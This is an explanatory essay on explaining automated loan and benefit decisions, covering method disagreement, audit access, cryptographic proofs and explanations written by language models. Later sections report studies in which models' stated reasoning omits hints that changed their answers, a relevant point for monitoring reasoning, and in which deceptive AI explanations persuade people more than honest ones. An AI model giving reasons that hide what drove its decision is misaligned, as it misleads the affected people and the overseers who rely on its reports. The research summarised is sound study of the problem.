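Most research on explanation methods assumes that everyone involved wants the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context. An engineer looking for a fault, for example, has good reason to choose the most revealing explanation. In an adversarial context, such as a contested loan refusal, the bank produces an explanation that the applicant may use against it, so the bank has an incentive to choose one that is hard to challenge.

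The bank can choose from many explanations for the same decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset. The bank can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the group with which it compares the applicant. Its choice of model can change the explanation too. In one medical dataset, two models gave the same prediction for 94% of patients, yet SHAP could give different reasons for a prediction on which they agreed. Providers can also deliberately design explanations to mislead.

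*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often explanation methods conflict. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

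The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of top reasons that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = number of facts in both top-k lists ÷ k

If one method gives income, debt, missed payments and age as the top four reasons, and another gives debt, income, occupation and savings, they share two of the four, so their agreement is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Rank agreement is a stricter measure that counts a shared reason only if it has the same position in both lists. Here it would be zero, because income and debt have swapped places.

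The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 facts about each person, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. When Krishna and colleagues asked another group of practitioners how they resolve such conflicts, 86% of the answers were either a rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know.

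Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. But even the invented bank's one-line formula gave three different "main reasons" for one refusal, so ambiguity alone is not a reason to prefer simple models. The formula's advantage is that the applicant can see everything that counted, whichever reason the bank picks. Regulators could also prescribe a method and a comparison group in advance, so that the bank could not pick whichever suited it, though the prescribed method might be no more correct than the others.

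Explanation methods can give different answers about how much a missed payment mattered, but not about whether it was in the file or whether the score was 54. An explanation limited to such facts gives the bank much less room to choose what to say.

According to Bordt and colleagues, anyone with enough access to check an explanation can more usefully test the model itself. An examiner who can run test files through the bank's model should ignore the bank's explanations and look for discrimination directly, using data she has chosen herself. This is good advice for an examiner, but the applicant usually has no such access and still needs a written explanation.

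### Who should look inside?

Examiners might work for a regulator, a court or an independent auditing firm. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, examiners can only enter inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, they can study the model's parameters and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

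*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. This access gives them concrete evidence about the system itself, works for any type of model, and lets them repeat a test as often as they like. For example, they could submit thousands of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

Tests of this kind can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one file in 50,000, an auditor who runs 10,000 random files has only an 18% chance of seeing it. An engineer who reads the code might find it in minutes. The system in the test may also behave differently from the one in use. Volkswagen, for example, designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, *Accountable Algorithms*, 2017).

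The designers of the American health-care algorithm had chosen the wrong target. Researchers exposed this using knowledge of the target and patients' medical records, without tracing the model's calculations; white-box access would not have been enough. In the Houston teachers' case, however, the experts needed to reproduce the scores, and SAS gave them too little access to do so.

None of this requires a company to publish its model. Under the EU's trade-secret rule, it can show the model to an authority or a court while keeping it from applicants and competitors.

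### Proving that the bank followed its own rule

An auditor who approves a bank's model in January can't be sure that the bank is still using it in June. Kroll and colleagues describe how an organisation could prove that it still uses the approved model without publishing it. They aim for procedural regularity, which means the organisation applies the same rule to everyone and fixes the rule before it knows whom it will affect.

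They rely on two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank's computer turns a file into a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. The bank publishes the code and keeps a digital key. If it later opens the envelope with the key, anyone can confirm that the file hasn't changed. The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Two millionaires could use one to find out which of them is richer without either learning how much the other has.

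The invented bank could combine them like this:

1. Before it accepts applications, it publishes commitment A, which seals its model and pass mark.
2. When it refuses the applicant, it publishes commitment B, which seals the facts it used about her, and commitment C, which seals the result.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the model in A, applied to the facts in B, gives the result in C.
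4. If she sues, the court can order the bank to open the envelopes.

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the formula or the applicant's debts. The proof would succeed even if a clerk had mistyped her income, so the bank could also give her the key to B to let her see which facts it sealed.

Kroll and colleagues stress that the proof doesn't show the rule is a good one. A bank could prove that it subtracts five points from everyone who applies at night and still give no reason for the rule. It could also prove some other properties of the rule, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been different.

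*FairZK* (2025) describes a system that can prove a large model meets a mathematical standard of fairness without revealing the model's parameters. It produced the proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Someone still has to decide whether that standard is the right one for lending.

### The bank must explain, but the supplier has the evidence

Often no single organisation controls the whole decision, although these methods assume that one does. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published on 25 November 2026, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot describe decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions. The bank may have to explain the result while its software supplier, a cloud company and the developer of an underlying model each hold part of the evidence.

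Companies often record only what went into an AI service and what came out. They may not record the model's version, its settings, which thresholds applied or what other software did to the output. Suppliers also update their models. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant in March, the supplier replaces the model in June, and she complains in September. The bank reruns her file and gets 61 points instead of 54. Without the March version, nobody can tell whether the first score was a mistake or the new model uses a different scoring method.

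A bank can make a supplier's AI system easier to check by signing a contract that requires the supplier to keep every version, announce changes and give auditors access. Small lenders may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, and most firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A law that puts duties only on deployers, such as banks, will therefore produce many explanations that they can't check. The law should also require suppliers to provide the evidence deployers need to check them.

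### Looking inside a large model

Full access helps only if experts can make sense of what they find. TabPFN is a large neural network trained on many tables that can make predictions about new ones, often more accurately than gradient boosting. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still understand very little about how such models reach their predictions.

The study tested whether a network's internal numbers include the quantities a person would calculate on the way to an answer, such as the intermediate results in a sum with several steps. It found evidence of structured internal calculation, which suggests that experts may one day be able to follow more of this calculation.

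Looking inside a network is of limited use to an auditor today. Finding the ratio of debt to income there would show that the network contains the information, but not that it caused a particular refusal. An auditor could use such findings to decide what to test, but would still have to change the inputs and watch the outputs. A bank that needs a complete account of how the model used each fact can't yet get one this way.

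### What experts have to check

The access an examiner needs depends on the question:

| Question | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|
| Would the applicant get the same result if only her sex were different? | Permission to run test files |
| Did the bank apply the same model to everyone? | Commitments and proofs, or a record of every version |
| Is a weight wrong, or does the software read an empty box as zero? | The model and the code around it |
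| Why does the model count the time of day? | Records of how the provider developed it |
| Does the bank's advice still hold if the applicant's age or job changes? | The model, or enough test files to find the limits |

The applicant never has to see this material, but experts have to examine it for her. Newman argues in her Brookings commentary that users shouldn't have to judge whether a system is good enough or force changes when it isn't, and she calls for independent audits and updated liability rules.

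For some black boxes, even experts with full access could not confidently answer the third question in the table. Outside tests may be enough if mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. When a mistake could make someone lose their home or spend years in prison, Rudin's stricter proposal is persuasive wherever a simple model works equally well. If the simple model is clearly less accurate, the organisation has to weigh its extra mistakes against the faults that nobody could find in the black box. It should publish the figures behind that choice, because the people it decides about suffer the consequences either way.

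## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a refusal letter in seconds and answer the applicant's questions about it, but the letter can be convincing even when it is wrong.

The bank can catch such a mistake more easily if its scoring model made the decision and a language model only wrote the explanation, because the bank can check the explanation against the scoring model. If the bank used a language model to decide from the applicant's file, the same system produced both the refusal and the reasons, and there is no formula to check the reasons against.

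### From a score to a letter

At the invented bank, the first arrangement would have four steps:

1. The scoring model gives the applicant 54 points, so the bank refuses the loan.
2. An explanation program works out how many points each fact cost her compared with the average applicant.
3. The bank's software puts these numbers into a prompt, the written instructions for the language model.
4. The language model writes the letter.

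Errors can enter at every step. If the file contains someone else's missed payment, the letter will repeat the mistake. If the prompt leaves out what the program compared her with, the language model may write that her income is too low, even though people who only just pass earn as much as she does on average. The language model may also add a plausible reason of its own, such as "Your debts are high for your income", when the bank's formula never compares the two.

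*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of such a process matter most, using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. An explanation program might produce "lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: -0.15", and a language model could turn this into a sentence saying that last week's high consumption raised the forecast and the time of year lowered it. The study varied the forecasting model, the language model, the prompt, and whether the language model received such feature attributions at all. Two language models then rated the 660 explanations from one to five on accuracy, helpfulness, and relevance to lay readers and to experts.

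The choice of language model affected the ratings most. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and those of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two raters, which may have raised its score. Attributions made hardly any difference: explanations averaged 4.28 with them and 4.24 without. This is worrying, because a language model without attributions had no information about which facts had driven the forecast, yet its explanations scored almost as well. The accuracy rating couldn't reveal this problem, since it measured only whether the text matched the information in the prompt.

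When the forecasts came without attributions, explanations of a traditional statistical model scored lowest, even though an expert can read that model's weights. A bank that switches to an interpretable model therefore can't assume that a language model will explain it well. But no people rated the explanations, so the study can't show which ones a householder would have understood.

### A true reason that doesn't help

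A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. The language model Gemma-4-12B was given the rules and the application, and it explained that the family's assets were too high. That was true, and the model cited the right regulation, but it didn't mention the home. A family that spent a year bringing its assets under the limit would be refused again because of the home.

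*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Three sets covered American food assistance, public housing and student aid. The other four determined whether a computer system should allow a request, such as editing a document. In every case a program applied the rules, and the language model only explained the result.

The test asks whether an explanation gives recourse. Let x be the application and C the facts the explanation cites, leaving out anything that defines the request itself, such as which grant a student wants. The explanation passes if

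decision(x′) = approve for at least one x′ that differs from x only in C.

The explanation fails if C contains only the family's assets, because no change to C leads to approval, but it passes if C also contains the home. A single reason is enough only when it shares a fact with every other reason. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debts and a low income, or high debts and a short credit history. Someone refused on both grounds needs to hear only one of them in full, because lowering the debts would deal with both.

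Such overlaps were rare. In six of the seven sets of rules, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single correct reason that was enough. The invented bank's formula is less strict because extra income can make up for a missed payment, whereas no amount of income makes up for owning a home under rules that bar homeowners.

The models differed widely. These are results for some of them on 210 refusals, nearly all with two or more separate reasons:

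| Language model | Explanations that gave recourse | When asked to name every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 70% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 99% |

Gemma-3-12B named a true reason 88% of the time but usually stopped too early, so its low score came from leaving reasons out rather than inventing them. Letting models reason before answering helped a great deal, but refusals with four or more separate reasons remained hard, and the five commercial models, including the last four in the table, averaged 84% on them. Arunkumar points out that an American lender that stops at four reasons, as official guidance suggests, can still fail an applicant who has a fifth.

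An organisation might ask a second language model to check the first one's letters, but the result depends on how the question is worded. When Arunkumar asked three models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they rated at least 84% of explanations four or five out of five. Given one explanation that gave recourse and one that didn't, GPT-6 Luna would have rated the first higher only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the question was whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna would have rated the first higher 97% of the time.

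A simpler remedy for an agency that owns the rules is to compute every reason with ordinary software and put the list in the prompt. With that list, three of the weaker models gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. When Gemma-4-31B had to explain refusals without access to the rules, its rate of giving recourse fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on housing.

Even these figures overstate the models' performance, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, including a change it never mentions. Arunkumar also had software carry out the exact changes that 13 models recommended to applicants. Depending on the model, between 8% and 56% of the explanations gave advice that led to approval.

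Some people can't get approval whatever they do, for example because of their immigration status. Among refusals with several reasons, this was the case for 45% in food assistance and 86% in housing. The study counts every possible combination of facts once, so the shares among real applicants will differ. These people need to hear that no change would help, but the study did not measure whether language models tell them.

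### When the language model makes the decision

Now suppose the bank gives the applicant's file to a language model instead of a scoring model. The language model refuses the loan and writes that the missed payment was the reason.

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next. When someone asks it for a reason, it produces one that fits the patterns of human writing in its training data. This process doesn't guarantee that the reason matches the calculation behind the decision. Lenders often cite missed payments when they refuse loans, so the model might cite missed payments even if the applicant's postcode had made the difference.

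A language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the answer was always A. The hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points, but the models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. This matters to researchers who monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

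*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns the idea into a rule that an explanation should mention an added fact if and only if that fact changed the decision. For example, the bank could add a line about the applicant's hobbies to her file and run the model again. The explanation would break the rule if it cited the hobbies when the decision stayed the same, or left them out when the decision changed. The paper proposes rewarding models during training for following the rule.

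Planted hints have become less useful as a test because newer models seldom fall for them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how far an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign, and asked for a yes or no and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

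gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%.

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some real information about how it decided. They were also 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This is modest evidence that language models have some access to their own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection, and an advantage this small is consistent with that view.

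Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model that wrote them, misled all five predicting models into giving the wrong answer. The rate was about 6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8% for GPT-5.2, both of which have since been superseded. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who had read only the first explanation would not have known that gender might matter.

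Overall, though, the misleading explanations did not mainly hide prejudice. When models guessed people's incomes, for example, their explanations misled more often about education and occupation than about race or sex.

It is unclear whether progress in AI will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name a change that would reverse their decision, and then made the change. With each doubling in model size, the decision actually flipped 12 percentage points more often. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations also improved with size in two families of open models, but saw no clear trend among commercial ones.

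A language model may also give different answers to the same question, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out. The applicant might be refused at ten o'clock and approved at eleven, and then no list of facts from her file could fully explain the refusal. The bank could run her file many times, with and without the missed payment, and count the refusals. But if the bank has to do that to find out why its system refused her, it would do better to let a scoring model decide and use the language model only to write the letter.

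### Fluent explanations and belief

Readers often miss a language model's mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers to exam and trivia questions, mostly with explanations by the language models that had produced the answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants rated a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the correct answer at least 75% of the time.

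Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's internal probability did help, so that an uncertain answer began with a phrase like "I am not sure". This is a reason for the bank to keep letters short and state doubts openly. However, the participants were judging quiz answers on subjects they mostly knew little about, whereas an applicant knows whether she missed a payment.

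False explanations can be more persuasive than honest ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from one (definitely false) to five (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. When the system wrongly labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by about 0.7 points. A made-up explanation added another 0.3 points. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected, and those who thought they knew the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation.

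The explanations came from GPT-3, a very old model, but the researchers picked the best ones, so newer models would probably do at least as well. Participants were less convinced when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. That offers little protection against a refusal letter that gives a false reason, because "You missed a payment, so we consider you a higher risk" is logical even if the applicant never missed a payment.

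### Asking follow-up questions

The main thing a language model adds is the chance to ask questions, which a printed letter can't answer. With a chatbot, the applicant could ask what counts as a missed payment, whether her new job makes a difference, or what would happen if the bank removed the entry that isn't hers. This suits the way people explain things to one another.

The first results were discouraging. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, 306 people judged loan applications with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Some could also explore explanations on a dashboard, and others could question a chatbot based on GPT-4. Compared with dashboard users, chatbot users relied on facts that less closely matched those the system weighted most. They were also easier to mislead. When people started with the right answer and the system gave the wrong one, those without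 explanations kept their answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for dashboard users and 11% for chatbot users.

A chatbot can do better if it tells people what an explanation leaves out. In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, people looked at feature attributions for a refused request to raise a credit card limit. One reasoned that three facts had counted against the applicant, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The attributions don't support this, because the values might instead have been too high. An ordinary chatbot often failed to correct such ideas when it gave extra information.

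The researchers then built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and fetches one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

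| | Feature attributions | Curves showing the effect of changing one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49% | 40% |
| Chatbot that states the explanation's limits | 62% | 49% |
| Chatbot that also fetches a suitable explanation | 76% | 72% |

Part of the gain may come from practice, because the chatbot had spent several minutes showing people which questions an explanation can't answer. But users of the full chatbot also got more of the answerable questions right, so they hadn't simply learned to reply "cannot tell" more often.

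The language model in *Explanation Navigator* interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary software uses the model that made the decision to calculate every number. The invented bank could use the same design. If the applicant asks what her score would be without the missed payment, the chatbot should run her file through the scoring model and report the answer, 64 points, instead of generating a plausible one. It should also tell her that that score would have been enough for the loan, and how to dispute the missed-payment entry. The bank would need to keep a record of the conversation, because she may act on something the chatbot told her that isn't in any letter.
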